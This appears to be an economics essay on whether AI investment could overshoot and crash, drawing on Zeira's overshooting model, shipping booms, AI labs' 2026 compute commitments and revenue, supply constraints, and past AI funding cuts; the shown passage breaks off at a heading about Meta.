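Prices can overshoot even if investors use all the available information correctly. *Informational overshooting, booms, and crashes* (Zeira 1997, published in a journal in 1999) shows how this can happen when a market is expanding and nobody knows how large it will become. The paper starts with a share whose dividend grows at a steady rate until some unknown date and then stays level. Each year of growth rules out an earlier end, so investors expect a higher final dividend and pay more for the share. When growth stops, they learn that the dividend will rise no further, and the price falls at once.

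During the boom, the share price p changes according to:

dp/dt = (r + h)(p − P)

Here r is the interest rate and h is the yearly chance that growth ends, given that it has not ended yet. P is the price the share would have if growth stopped today, which is the current dividend divided by r. Zeira proves that p is above P throughout the boom, except in the rare case where growth lasts as long as anyone thought possible.

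The size of the crash is easy to work out if h is constant. With dividends growing at a rate a, the price falls by this fraction when growth ends:

a/(r + h)

If dividends grow 10% a year, the interest rate is 5% and growth has a 15% chance of ending each year, the price is twice P and halves when growth ends. While the boom lasts, a shareholder earns 2.5% a year in dividends and 10% from the rising price. The risk of losing half the investment amounts to an average loss of 7.5% a year. That leaves an expected return of 5%, the same as the interest rate, so investors did not overpay given what they knew.

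In Zeira's model, the perceived excess return is zero on average, whereas investors in Caballero's June model overestimate returns during a boom. Anyone looking back after the crash in Zeira's model would probably still call the earlier price a bubble. That crash doesn't require bad results, because dividends only have to stop growing.

Zeira then extends the idea to an economy that builds capital. Additional capital is productive up to a limit X and useless beyond it, and companies discover X only when they reach it. Until then, Tobin's q is above 1 and they expand as fast as they can. The model applies directly to AI if X is the amount of computing that customers will pay for at a profitable price.

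Only prices overshoot in this model, because companies can stop building as soon as they reach the limit. If capacity took time to build, the capital stock would overshoot too. If capacity doubles every year and takes one year to build, an industry that reaches its limit has as much capacity under construction as in use. If it takes two years to build, the industry has three times as much under construction as in use.

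A second version of the model replaces the productivity limit with an unknown number of new investors. When buying shares becomes cheaper or easier, new people enter the market, and prices rise until no more are left to enter. Zeira compares this with the United States in the 1980s, when deregulation made investing easier and the number of shareholders rose from 30 million in 1980 to 47 million in 1985, before the crash of 1987. Anthropic's stock-market listing may have had a similar effect on a smaller scale, since it let the general public buy shares in a leading AI lab.

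The historical evidence is only suggestive. Zeira chose episodes that ended in crashes, including those in Chile, Japan and Israel, and did not count financial liberalizations that passed without one. He also allows that mass psychology makes both booms and crashes more extreme. But the model, unlike pure mania, explains why share prices after the crashes of 1929 and 1987 were at first still higher than before the booms. This pattern suggests that the companies had become more profitable.

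*Slow Boom, Sudden Crash*, a 2005 paper in the *Journal of Economic Theory*, gives another reason why prices might fall faster than they rise. In its model, good times bring more economic activity and therefore more public information. Investors notice quickly when conditions worsen during a boom, but are slow to recognize an improvement during a slump because there is less to observe. An AI boom produces a great deal of information about how customers use existing models, but little of it concerns the newest data centers because of the lead time between spending and results.

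### Shipowners and their rivals' orders

Ships take a long time to build, and the shipping industry has a long record of booms and busts, so economists have used it to study overbuilding. In *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, Greenwood and Hanson (2015) studied dry bulk ships, which carry cargo such as grain and coal, between 1976 and 2010. When ships' earnings were high, used ships were expensive and owners ordered many new ones. Investors who bought ships at those times later earned low returns.

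Greenwood and Hanson attribute this to two errors. Shipowners expect unusually high demand to last longer than it does, and they underestimate how many ships their competitors will order in response to the same demand. They report in their 2013 working paper that a model fits the data only if it includes both errors.

An invented example shows why the combination is damaging. A ship has to earn $2 million a year to be worth building, and every ten ships added to the fleet reduce each ship's annual earnings by $1 million. A surge in demand raises earnings to $3 million a year per ship, but half the surge will have faded by the time new ships arrive.

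| Owners' error | Ships ordered | Yearly earnings per ship on delivery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | $2.0 million |
| Expecting the whole surge to last | 10 | $1.5 million |
| Overlooking half of all orders | 10 | $1.5 million |
| Both | 20 | $0.5 million |

Either error alone doubles orders and leaves earnings $0.5 million short. Together they quadruple orders and leave earnings $1.5 million short, because owners overlook half of an order total that was already too high.

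Shipowners don't see their competitors' new ships until it is too late to cancel their own orders. The lead time can also get longer during a boom, as shipyards fill up. *Time to Build and Fluctuations in Bulk Shipping* (Kalouptsidi, 2014) models the industry to measure the effects of both the construction lag and its lengthening when owners order heavily. AI companies face a similar problem when they all want chips and power connections at the same time.

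AI differs from shipping in ways that limit the comparison. Hyperscalers publish their capex plans every quarter, so they almost certainly know what their rivals are building, though they may still expect to take customers from one another. Extra compute can also improve the product and create new demand, while extra ships do not make shipping better. And a glut of chips should clear faster than a glut of ships, because chips become obsolete within a few years.

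Extrapolation is a more obvious risk in AI. Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold every year and was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Data centers take a year or two to build, so the company had to choose its capacity long before it could check the forecast. Amodei said that Anthropic had deliberately bought too little to serve tenfold growth. If it had bought $1 trillion of compute a year and revenue had reached only $800 billion, it could not have avoided bankruptcy.

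### Booms and busts in a simulated market

*Toward a new AI winter?* shows that delays can produce repeated cycles even without investors who form expectations. For each technology, the model tracks supply x, demand y and investment z:

change in x = bz − dx

change in y = ry(1 − y/u) − αxy

change in z = αxy − cz

Investment gradually adds to supply, and old supply wears out. Demand recovers toward a market capacity u, but falls when customers buy. Sales (αxy) attract new investment. Supply therefore responds to earlier sales, and by the time new supply arrives, it can use up demand faster than demand recovers. Sales then fall, investment declines, and the cycle begins again.

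The outcome depends on α, the strength of the investment response. With the paper's values, supply disappears if α is below 0.001 and settles at a steady level if α is between 0.001 and about 0.005. Above 0.005, the market goes through regular cycles that never die out. Both thresholds are inversely proportional to u, so a response that lets supply settle in a small market can cause cycles in a larger one.

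The full model links ten technologies, each with about five neighbors. Growing demand for neighboring technologies raises a technology's market capacity, which never falls. If this influence is strong enough, irregular booms and busts occur even at an α of 0.001, a fifth of the value needed for an isolated technology. The booms generally grow larger until demand collapses to zero. Two simulations that start almost identically diverge, a sign of chaos, but the gap takes about 1,000 time steps to grow 2.7-fold.

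These results follow from the equations, but the connection to AI is an assumption. Roman and Bertolotti, who built the model, chose the parameters to illustrate different kinds of behavior rather than estimating them from data. They assumed that investment responds directly to sales, that all ten technologies behave alike, and that demand recovers after a purchase as hunger returns after a meal. The model has no share prices, loans or expectations, so it cannot show how a loss of confidence would spread.

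The comparison with real data is also loose. The simulated cycles resemble the booms and busts in 6.1 million sales of non-fungible tokens (NFTs, tradable certificates for digital items) from 2017 to 2021, but many other models could produce a similar curve, and NFTs were much closer to pure speculation than computing services are. The most useful finding for AI is that a larger market can be less stable, because supply may not arrive when customers want it, even as capacity grows.

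### Commitments that outlast optimism

AI labs often cannot cut spending as soon as sales disappoint, because they have already committed to future payments. Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing showed about $895.4 billion in spending commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, Fortune, 2026). A later amendment raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026).

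Earlier figures were much lower. A confidential prospectus that Reuters saw in September gave a total of at least $518 billion. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) drew on the first public filing a month later. These totals may not cover the same obligations, so some of the increase may not be new spending.

The September prospectus gives the most detail about the terms, as reported in KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

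| Supplier | Amount, $ billions | Can Anthropic get out? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom-related equipment leases | 161.2 | Only after a default |
| Google | At least 111.1 | No, it must pay any shortfall |
| Amazon | At least 110 | No, on similar terms to Google |
| xAI | Up to 84.5 | Largely, with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | 31.4 | Only if Microsoft seriously breaches the contract |
| AMD | More than 20 | No terms reported |

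About 80% of the total was non-cancelable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the computers, and the proportion was probably similar in November. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) puts the part that is conditional or can be terminated at $213.8 billion, or 24%. The stated total leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

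Anthropic has a good reason to sign long-term computing contracts, because a lab that keeps its freedom to cut spending pays more for computing in good times. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had to buy computing at short notice, which cost significantly more than its long-term deals. It gave this as the main reason for an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter.

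The payments are spread over almost two decades. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026 and expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. If the second figure includes the first, payments will average about $117 billion a year from October 2027. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year, and would have to grow to about 1.7 times that rate to match those payments.

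At the third quarter's growth rate of 47%, that would take less than half a year. But if revenue stayed at $68 billion a year, Anthropic would need about $49 billion a year from other sources for these contracts alone. Its $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit could cover this shortfall until about the second half of 2030, but only if it had no other costs. The calculation excludes the money from its November listing.

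Growth has already slowed from 144% in the second quarter to a quarterly rate of 47%, which is equivalent to about 4.7-fold growth a year. That is close to the fivefold rate that Amodei had said would bankrupt a company that bought compute for tenfold growth. Anthropic did not buy that much. EconoTimes reports that Amodei plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning that he expects growth to be higher about nine times out of ten. This protects the company only if its estimate of the 10th percentile is right, and nobody has much experience with businesses that grow this fast.

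When investor opinion turns, contracts with fixed payments delay the effect on spending. If revenue came in 20% below plan, a lab without such contracts could cut its compute budget by 20%, but a lab with them would have to keep spending and cover the shortfall from its reserves or from new investors. During this time, the spending trend still looks healthy to outsiders, even though the reason for it has gone.

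If investors refuse to fill the gap, the lab eventually defaults, and the whole payment is at risk instead of a fifth of it. Its suppliers then lose revenue they had counted on when they built the data centers. Google and Amazon could probably absorb such a loss, since the September figures come to about $15 billion and $11 billion a year. Lenders who financed equipment for a single lab would be more exposed. They could take back the chips, but they would have to find new customers while other labs were probably cutting back too.

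### Compute that companies have already paid for

Delays also affect how quickly a loss of confidence would slow AI progress. In a discussion of a possible crash in AI shares, one reader argued that it would damage AI more than the dot-com crash damaged the internet, because AI progress depends on exponential growth in investment. The writer Benjamin Todd replied that much of the coming growth in compute will result from investment already made. If companies cut capex now, the effects might take a couple of years to appear, and further advances in the meantime might persuade investors to return. His reply convinced the reader that falling investment and slower progress were less likely to reinforce each other strongly.

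If new capacity has a lead time of two years, the $226 billion that hyperscalers spent in 2024 pays for the capacity that enters service in 2026. The $381 billion from 2025 pays for the capacity that arrives in 2027, and the $755 billion forecast for 2026 pays for the capacity that arrives in 2028. Even if the companies halved their capex in 2027, the capacity added each year would grow by 69% in 2027 and 98% in 2028, and would not shrink until 2029.

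A two-year lead time is probably too long an estimate for some of this spending. Companies can buy chips in about half a year, and they can leave a finished building empty if they no longer want the chips. Todd's argument is therefore stronger for buildings and power plants than for chips. With an average lead time of one year, the cut would reduce new capacity in 2028.

Weak demand could speed up research for a while. In another of Amodei's examples, a lab spends $100 billion a year on compute and uses half of that compute to serve customers, who pay $150 billion. If customers want only half as much, revenue falls to $75 billion and the lab loses $25 billion, but the compute available for research rises from $50 billion to $75 billion. Investors would then see both better models and worse finances, and might disagree about which is the better guide to the lab's prospects.

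The same delay makes the financial side of a downturn worse. New data centers would keep opening for a year or two after demand fell short of expectations, pushing down the price of computing and the returns on all existing capacity. Cheaper computing would help researchers, but the lower returns would give investors another reason to stay away. Investors would return before the cuts take effect only if better models raised their expectations more than falling returns lowered them.

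Todd had also argued that share prices could crash without a large fall in investment, because the hyperscalers' revenues do not fluctuate much with the economy. In the same reply, Todd conceded that this had seemed more plausible at the time of the original essay. Capex had since grown much larger relative to revenue, and debt appeared to fund much more of it. Lenders can stop lending at any time, so spending cuts would probably begin sooner than when the companies could fund everything themselves. Data centers already under construction would still open, but fewer would follow.

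## When chips, power and customers set the pace instead

Investors' confidence changes AI spending only when money is the limiting factor. A company with plenty of cash still has to wait for chips, buildings and power, and its suppliers then determine how much it can spend. Spending in any year is the smaller of two amounts:

spending = min(funding, supply)

AI spending is limited by both funding, which is what investors, lenders and the companies' own cash flow would pay for, and supply, which is what suppliers can deliver. If supply was the tighter limit in 2026, companies would have spent about as much even if investors and lenders had been less enthusiastic, and the reflexive account gives investors' beliefs too much weight.

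Suppose investors would fund $1,200 billion of AI capacity this year, but suppliers can deliver only $800 billion. Companies spend $800 billion and queue for the rest. If investors become warier and will fund only $900 billion, the queue shrinks from $400 billion to $100 billion, but companies still spend $800 billion. Spending falls only if funding drops by more than a third. If it drops by half, to $600 billion, companies spend 25% less and some factories stand idle.

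This protection lasts only as long as the queue. In the table, suppliers expand by 50% a year and funding grows by 25%. The last two columns show what happens if funding is a quarter lower throughout.

| Year | Supply, $ billions | Funding | Spending | Funding after the loss of confidence | Spending after the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 1,200 | 800 | 900 | 800 |
| 1 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 1,200 | 1,125 | 1,125 |
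| 2 | 1,800 | 1,875 | 1,800 | 1,406 | 1,406 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 2,344 | 2,344 | 1,758 | 1,758 |

The loss of confidence has no effect in year 0, but it reduces spending by 6% in year 1 and 22% in year 2. Even without it, spending growth drops from 50% to 30% in year 3, when supply overtakes funding.

The example keeps prices fixed. If suppliers instead raised prices until the queue disappeared, buyers would pay $1,200 billion in year 0 for the same capacity, a premium of 50%. The loss of confidence would cut the premium to 12.5%. Spending in dollars would fall by a quarter at once, but companies would receive the same number of chips. Actual markets are somewhere between the two cases, because long-term contracts fix only some prices. A fall in capex during a shortage may therefore have little effect on AI progress.

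When chip supply limits spending, the loop gain is close to zero because companies can't buy more chips even if investors become more optimistic. The gain rises again once funding falls below what it would take to buy the available supply. Data from a shortage can therefore make the feedback between belief and spending look weaker than it will be later.

The limit on spending can also differ between companies. Microsoft has cash to spare, while Oracle depends on lenders. If lenders stopped lending to Oracle, the chips it could no longer afford would go to a richer company waiting for them. Total spending would fall only if none of the waiting companies could pay for the chips.

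### Late deliveries

Microsoft's October 2026 cut in its capex forecast, from $175 billion to $170 billion, is the clearest example of a supply limit. According to 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026), some of the company's contracts to rent AI chips from outside suppliers slipped into the first half of 2027. Long rentals like these can count as capex.

*Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter, after forecasting more than $50 billion. That shortfall is about as large as the cut for the whole year. Microsoft expects its spending to grow faster once the late capacity arrives, so it has only postponed some of it.

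Microsoft seems unlikely to be blaming its suppliers to hide weak demand or a shortage of money. Revenue at Azure, its cloud business, grew 48% in a year. The company also expects to keep generating free cash flow through its 2027 fiscal year, according to *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026). But Microsoft's cash makes it a poor guide to rivals that rely more on outside money.

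Other companies had similar delays. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) notes that IREN, which rents out AI computing, moved its target of more than $4 billion in annualized revenue into 2027. IREN earned $200 million from that business in its latest quarter, which is about a fifth of the target when annualized. The article also mentions reports that Microsoft was reviewing its relationships with specialist AI cloud companies, so some of the late capacity may never reach Microsoft.

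Buyers also behave as if computing is scarce. Anthropic, for example, paid a premium for computing at short notice. Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, according to Fitzgerald, plus $152 billion of leases that had not yet started and other obligations. The purchase commitments alone equal more than four years of capex at the 2026 rate. A company that could buy whatever it needed at any time would have little reason to commit so far ahead.

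### Chips or power

A working AI data center needs processors, memory chips, the packaging that joins them, a building and a grid connection or power plant. The scarcest of these limits how quickly computing capacity can be added. A delay alone does not show which one is scarce, because a missing transformer and a missing memory chip can both hold up a data center. Idle equipment and buildings would help distinguish the causes, since a power shortage would leave chips in storage while a chip shortage would leave finished buildings empty.

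There is good reason to expect power to become the limit. Wang and Chen cite an International Energy Agency projection that the world's data centers will use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025, an average increase of 93 a year. The 10 to 15 gigawatts that Amodei expected the AI industry to build in 2026 would use 88 to 131 terawatt-hours a year running constantly at full power.

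A year of construction at the 2026 pace could therefore account for about a year of the agency's projected growth in electricity use, and Amodei expected the pace to triple annually. Either electricity use will rise much faster than the agency projects, or companies will not be able to keep building that fast. The projection is a forecast of consumption, not a physical limit, but construction that tripled every year would soon need more power than almost any plausible growth in supply could provide.

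Gas turbines for new power plants take years to arrive. *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI* (Storm, 2025) reports that Mitsubishi was telling customers in 2025 that new orders would not arrive until 2030, and that GE Vernova was quoting dates after 2029. The cost of building an efficient gas plant had risen from $722 per kilowatt in 2022 to between $2,200 and $2,500, which adds about $1.5 to $1.8 billion to the cost of a one-gigawatt plant.

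### Suppliers have to believe in the boom too

Turbine makers could build more factories, but they doubt that demand will last. Storm explains that a turbine factory has to pay for itself over two or three decades, so at normal profit margins it is worth building only if AI demand continues for 10 to 30 years. The three largest manufacturers, which control over three quarters of the market, are therefore expanding slowly.

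A simple formula shows how much confidence a supplier needs. Suppose a factory earns a yearly profit π while the boom lasts and nothing afterward. If r is the interest rate and h is the chance each year that the boom ends, the factory is worth:

π/(r + h)

If the factory costs $1 billion and earns $150 million a year, and the interest rate is 5%, it is worth building only if h is below 10%, which means the manufacturer has to expect the boom to last more than ten years on average. A cloud company that earns 40 cents a year on each dollar of chips, the return that Wachter and Wachter's model requires, gets its money back in two and a half years. It can therefore reasonably buy chips for a boom too short to justify a turbine factory.

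Supply limits therefore partly reflect what suppliers believed several years earlier, when they decided how many factories to build. This adds a second, slower feedback loop alongside the one through share prices. If customers sign long contracts, as Alphabet has, suppliers become more willing to expand. If investors lose confidence during a shortage, spending may not change that year, but suppliers may cancel factories that would have allowed more spending later.

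Cautious suppliers also make the boom more stable. They choose to expand more slowly than customers want, which leaves them a backlog to work through in a downturn. But overoptimistic buyers can cause a shortage as easily as well-informed ones, so the shortage doesn't prove that the orders are well founded.

### What customers pay the labs

Only paying customers can justify the spending in the long run, however fast suppliers deliver. The two leading labs' revenue grew quickly in the third quarter of 2026, but their finances look very different. The Anthropic figures below come from Nolan, and the OpenAI figures from 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), which draws on reports by Bloomberg and The Wall Street Journal.

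| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth from the previous quarter | 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Revenue compared with a year earlier | 12 times | 2.6 times |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |
| Costs per dollar of revenue | $0.85 | $2.09 |

Anthropic's growth had slowed sharply since the second quarter, while OpenAI's had risen from 18%. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes OpenAI's recovery to competitive new models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on AI agents. Anthropic also cut prices, which reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, or roughly 3% of what it would otherwise have earned.

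Anthropic counts as revenue everything customers pay for its models through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of its sales through cloud partners. Anthropic's method is more useful for judging whether customers can support the spending, because it measures the full amount they pay.

This difference in accounting unsettled investors on October 8, 2026. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had told investors its annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion. A figure of about $70 billion had been circulating because investors had adjusted OpenAI's revenue to match Anthropic's method. Shares in the computing supplier CoreWeave fell 8% that day, Oracle's 6% and Nvidia's 3%. The report contained no news of lost customers, though it may not have caused all of the falls.

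### Sales that depend on investors

The table's last row helps separate outside demand from recycled investment. OpenAI's customers covered just under half of its costs in the third quarter, and its investors had to cover the rest. Anthropic's customers covered all of its adjusted costs, which exclude share-based pay and a charitable matching program. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, and that its cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026. At that point, it was paying for its computing largely with customers' money.

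OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If investors cover the same proportion of that as of its other costs, about $26 billion depends on their confidence. This equals about 8% of the combined annualized third-quarter revenue of Azure and Amazon's cloud business, AWS. The true share is lower because OpenAI also buys compute elsewhere. Most current cloud revenue would therefore continue if OpenAI's investors withdrew, although some other customers also rely on investors' money.

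Future cloud revenue is less secure. Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft. Anthropic owes these amounts even if it doesn't use the computing, but it pays only as the suppliers deliver it, so late construction delays the clouds' revenue as well as their spending. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time.

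Microsoft's share of these commitments equals about 7% of its $677 billion of contracted revenue. Smaller suppliers depend more on a few buyers. CoreWeave had a backlog of $132.5 billion at the end of September (Sean, 2026, *Revenue Backlog vs RPO*). Its largest customer supplied 30% of its revenue that quarter, and the largest customer of its competitor Nebius supplied 33%. These companies' filings identify large customers by letter, not name (Sean, 2026, *Customer Concentration, Explained*), so investors cannot easily tell how much of a backlog comes from labs.

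### How much capital customers can support

Wachter and Wachter's required return makes it possible to estimate how much AI capital the labs' customers can pay for. If customers pay R a year and a share s of that goes to the owners of the data centers, the capital they can support is:

K = sR/(r + δ)

As before, r is the required return of 15% and δ is the 25% of its value that equipment loses each year. The two labs' combined revenue was $27 billion in the third quarter, or $108 billion a year. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reports that computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Using that share for both labs gives:

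0.55 × 108/0.40 ≈ $150 billion

Even if every dollar of revenue went to data-center owners, the answer would be only $270 billion. Both figures are too high because they don't account for what the owners spend on electricity and staff.

Wachter and Wachter put the hyperscalers' capex at $381 billion in 2025 and about $755 billion in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped labs together use less than half of the world's AI compute, so the labs have to justify only part of this spending. Half of the 2025 capex is about $190 billion, or nearly $250 billion on Epoch AI's count, which includes finance leases. Both amounts lie between $150 billion and $270 billion. So the labs' customers were paying, at best, roughly enough to support the labs' part of the 2025 spending, but none of the 2026 spending.

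To support half of both years' capex, the labs would need about $410 billion of annual revenue, nearly four times the third-quarter rate. Their combined revenue grew about 48% that quarter. At that pace, they would reach $410 billion in less than a year, and at half that pace, in about a year and a half. If growth slowed to 10% a quarter, it would take three and a half years, and many of the chips would be obsolete by then.

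The answer also depends on how long equipment lasts. Alphabet puts about 65% of its technical spending into servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The other 35% goes into data centers, which last from seven to 40 years. Storm expects AI chips to become economically obsolete within two or three years. The table applies both estimates of equipment life to Alphabet's mix of spending, with an assumed life of 20 years for buildings.

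| Assumption about equipment | Required yearly payment per dollar of capital | Lab revenue needed |
|---|---|---|
| Servers last six years | $0.28 | $285 billion |
| Servers last three years | $0.38 | $400 billion |
| All equipment loses 25% a year | $0.40 | $410 billion |
| Servers last two years | $0.49 | $510 billion |

Investors were already counting on revenue of this size, but at a later date. PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030 to justify a valuation of $965 billion. Most of the capacity that companies paid for in 2026 will be in service by 2028, two years earlier.

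Cloud customers have to support much of the remaining capital. Azure's revenue reached $33.2 billion in the third quarter, up 48%, an annualized increase of about $43 billion. If each dollar of capital requires 40 cents of annual revenue, that increase would support up to $108 billion, less than two thirds of the $170 billion Microsoft expected to spend in 2026. The true amount is lower because Azure also has to pay for power and staff, and some of its growth comes from labs. But much of the capacity Microsoft paid for in 2026 had yet to earn any revenue.

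AWS is in a similar position. It spent $51.1 billion on capex in the third quarter, more than its $46 billion of revenue. Amazon's Andy Jassy said AWS could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Two years of 40% growth would raise its annual revenue by about $177 billion, enough to support at most $440 billion of new capital. At the third-quarter pace, AWS would spend about $410 billion on capex in two years, and Amazon plans to spend more in 2027. Even with that growth, almost all of the added revenue would have to go toward equipment, unless the equipment lasts longer than Wachter and Wachter assume.

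### Storm's case against the spending

In a December 2025 paper, Storm argues that AI companies will never earn enough to repay their investment, estimating that they will put more than $5 trillion into data centers between 2026 and 2030. Storm predicts that the cost of running models will rise faster than revenue, that companies will borrow heavily against chips that quickly become obsolete, and that suppliers will be unable to build data centers fast enough. Storm also expects larger language models to remain too unreliable for important work.

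Storm cites estimates of how much revenue the industry would need. JPMorgan calculated that it would need $650 billion a year indefinitely to earn a 10% return on its investments through 2030. The consultancy Bain estimated that it would need $2 trillion a year by 2030 and expected it to fall $800 billion short.

The JPMorgan figure is surprisingly low. On $5 trillion of investment, it is 13 cents a year per dollar invested, which leaves only 3 cents to replace worn-out equipment after the 10% return. At 40 cents per dollar, the requirement would be $2 trillion a year, which matches Bain's figure. If chips age as quickly as Storm expects, Storm's argument is stronger than the JPMorgan estimate suggests.

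Revenue in 2026 nevertheless contradicts part of the case. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs fell from about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% a year later. OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly half in the third quarter, while its adjusted costs rose by about a quarter. But Anthropic's improvement partly reversed that quarter, when its revenue grew by 47% while its total operating expenses grew by about 65% and its adjusted costs by just over half, largely because of expensive short-term computing.

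Even so, Storm's explanation for rising costs doesn't show that they must outpace revenue in the long run. The price of processing a token fell by about 98% between late 2022 and August 2025, but models used roughly 100 times as many tokens per query in 2025 as in 2021. Together, these changes would only double the cost of a query. Heavier use also brings in more revenue when customers pay by the token, though it is a problem for fixed-price subscriptions.

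OpenAI is even ahead of a target that Storm dismissed as impossible. The investor Tomasz Tunguz calculated that OpenAI's revenue would have to rise from $13 billion in 2025 to $983 billion in 2030 to support its plans. Revenue would have to multiply by about 2.4 each year, reaching $31 billion in 2026. OpenAI took in about $22 billion in the first nine months, so it could reach $31 billion even if its fourth-quarter revenue were lower than its third. The target still requires four more years of similar growth, and few companies of that size have grown so fast.

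Storm also underestimated the number of paying users, putting 5% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at about 4 million people instead of 40 million. A year later, OpenAI had more than 100 million subscribers. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, credited coding and security products for growth in its business sales, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*. Storm had listed code generation among the specialized uses of AI that work well without huge spending on general models, but companies such as OpenAI sell coding tools that run on those general models.

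Other evidence from 2026 supports Storm. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that Bain had surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and concluded that they had not received the value they expected from AI. Sam Altman called companies' concern about costs the fairest criticism of AI so far. The labs' revenue rose sharply in the following quarter, so the concern had not yet reduced overall sales. But companies can keep buying a new tool for a while without a clear benefit, and their contracts with Anthropic let them stop.

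Two of Storm's predictions conflict, at least in the short run. If suppliers can't build data centers quickly, computing should stay scarce and expensive, which protects the owners of existing chips. But Storm also describes a glut that was already causing price wars in 2025. Anthropic's expensive short-term computing suggests that a shortage describes 2026 better. A glut could still follow if suppliers catch up after demand has slowed.

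The financing argument may matter sooner than Storm expected. JPMorgan thought cash flow and high-grade bonds could cover the roughly $700 billion of data-center investment in 2026, but not the more than $1.4 trillion needed in 2030. Fitzgerald expects capex at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone to reach about $1 trillion in 2027, and another 40% increase would bring it to $1.4 trillion in 2028. If suppliers can deliver that much and JPMorgan is right about how much those sources can fund, financing would become the main limit on spending two years earlier than the bank projected.

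## What happened to spending when investors lost confidence

If financing becomes the main limit on AI spending, a loss of confidence should reduce spending more than it did when the hyperscalers could pay for everything from their own profits. Funders have lost confidence in AI or closely related projects several times before, and those episodes offer a rough test of the feedback loop. For each episode, the relevant facts are what news arrived, how far prices fell, how spending changed over the next year, and who was paying. If the loop is strong, spending should fall after prices do, and fall most where funders can easily withdraw their money.

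### Government cuts in the 1970s and 1980s

Governments paid for most AI research at the time of the first funding cuts, so those cuts did not involve a stock market. In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council and concluded that AI had not achieved what its researchers had promised. Britain then stopped funding AI at all but a few universities. In the United States, the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, also cut back. Its managers were unhappy with progress on speech recognition, but Congress had also passed the Mansfield Amendment in 1969, which required defense research to serve a direct military purpose, so some of the cuts would probably have come however well AI had performed.

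In the early 1980s, companies began buying expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. Many ran on Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for the programming language Lisp. The market for these machines collapsed in 1987, partly because ordinary workstations could by then do the same work for less. AI had also disappointed its backers. Expert systems had turned out to be costly to maintain, and DARPA's new computing chief, Jacob Schwartz, cut AI funding sharply.

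Both episodes resemble the loop running in reverse, with poor results leading to smaller budgets. They are a weak guide to the present because a few officials could then end most of the funding, whereas AI companies now have paying customers and many sources of money.

### Argo AI and Waymo

Self-driving cars are a closer comparison, because private investors funded their development and expected a profit. By 2022, many developers had missed their launch dates, and rising interest rates had made distant profits less attractive. Shares in Aurora, one of the developers, fell almost 90% that year. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, went public in October at a value of about $17 billion, though its owner, Intel, had once hoped for around $50 billion.

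Argo AI, a developer that depended on Ford and Volkswagen, closed the same month. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and said Argo had been unable to attract new investors. Ford had expected to bring the technology to market by 2021. It gave up because profits looked too far away, and put its money into simpler driver-assistance systems that it could sell sooner. Argo's cars were still improving. In May 2022, five months before the closure, they had begun driving in Miami and Austin without a human safety driver.

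Waymo, which belongs to Alphabet, also came under pressure from investors but survived. In November 2022, the hedge fund TCI publicly urged Alphabet to reduce Waymo's losses dramatically. Waymo cut about 8% of its staff in early 2023 and later stopped developing self-driving trucks, but Alphabet kept paying for the rest out of its advertising profits. In October 2024, Waymo raised $5.6 billion from Alphabet and outside investors.

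A rich and patient owner clearly helped Waymo, but Waymo's technology was also further along than Argo's. Waymo had been carrying paying passengers in Phoenix without safety drivers since 2020. Ford might have kept funding Argo if Argo had made as much progress, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the owner from that of the technology.

### Meta's smaller budget for 2023

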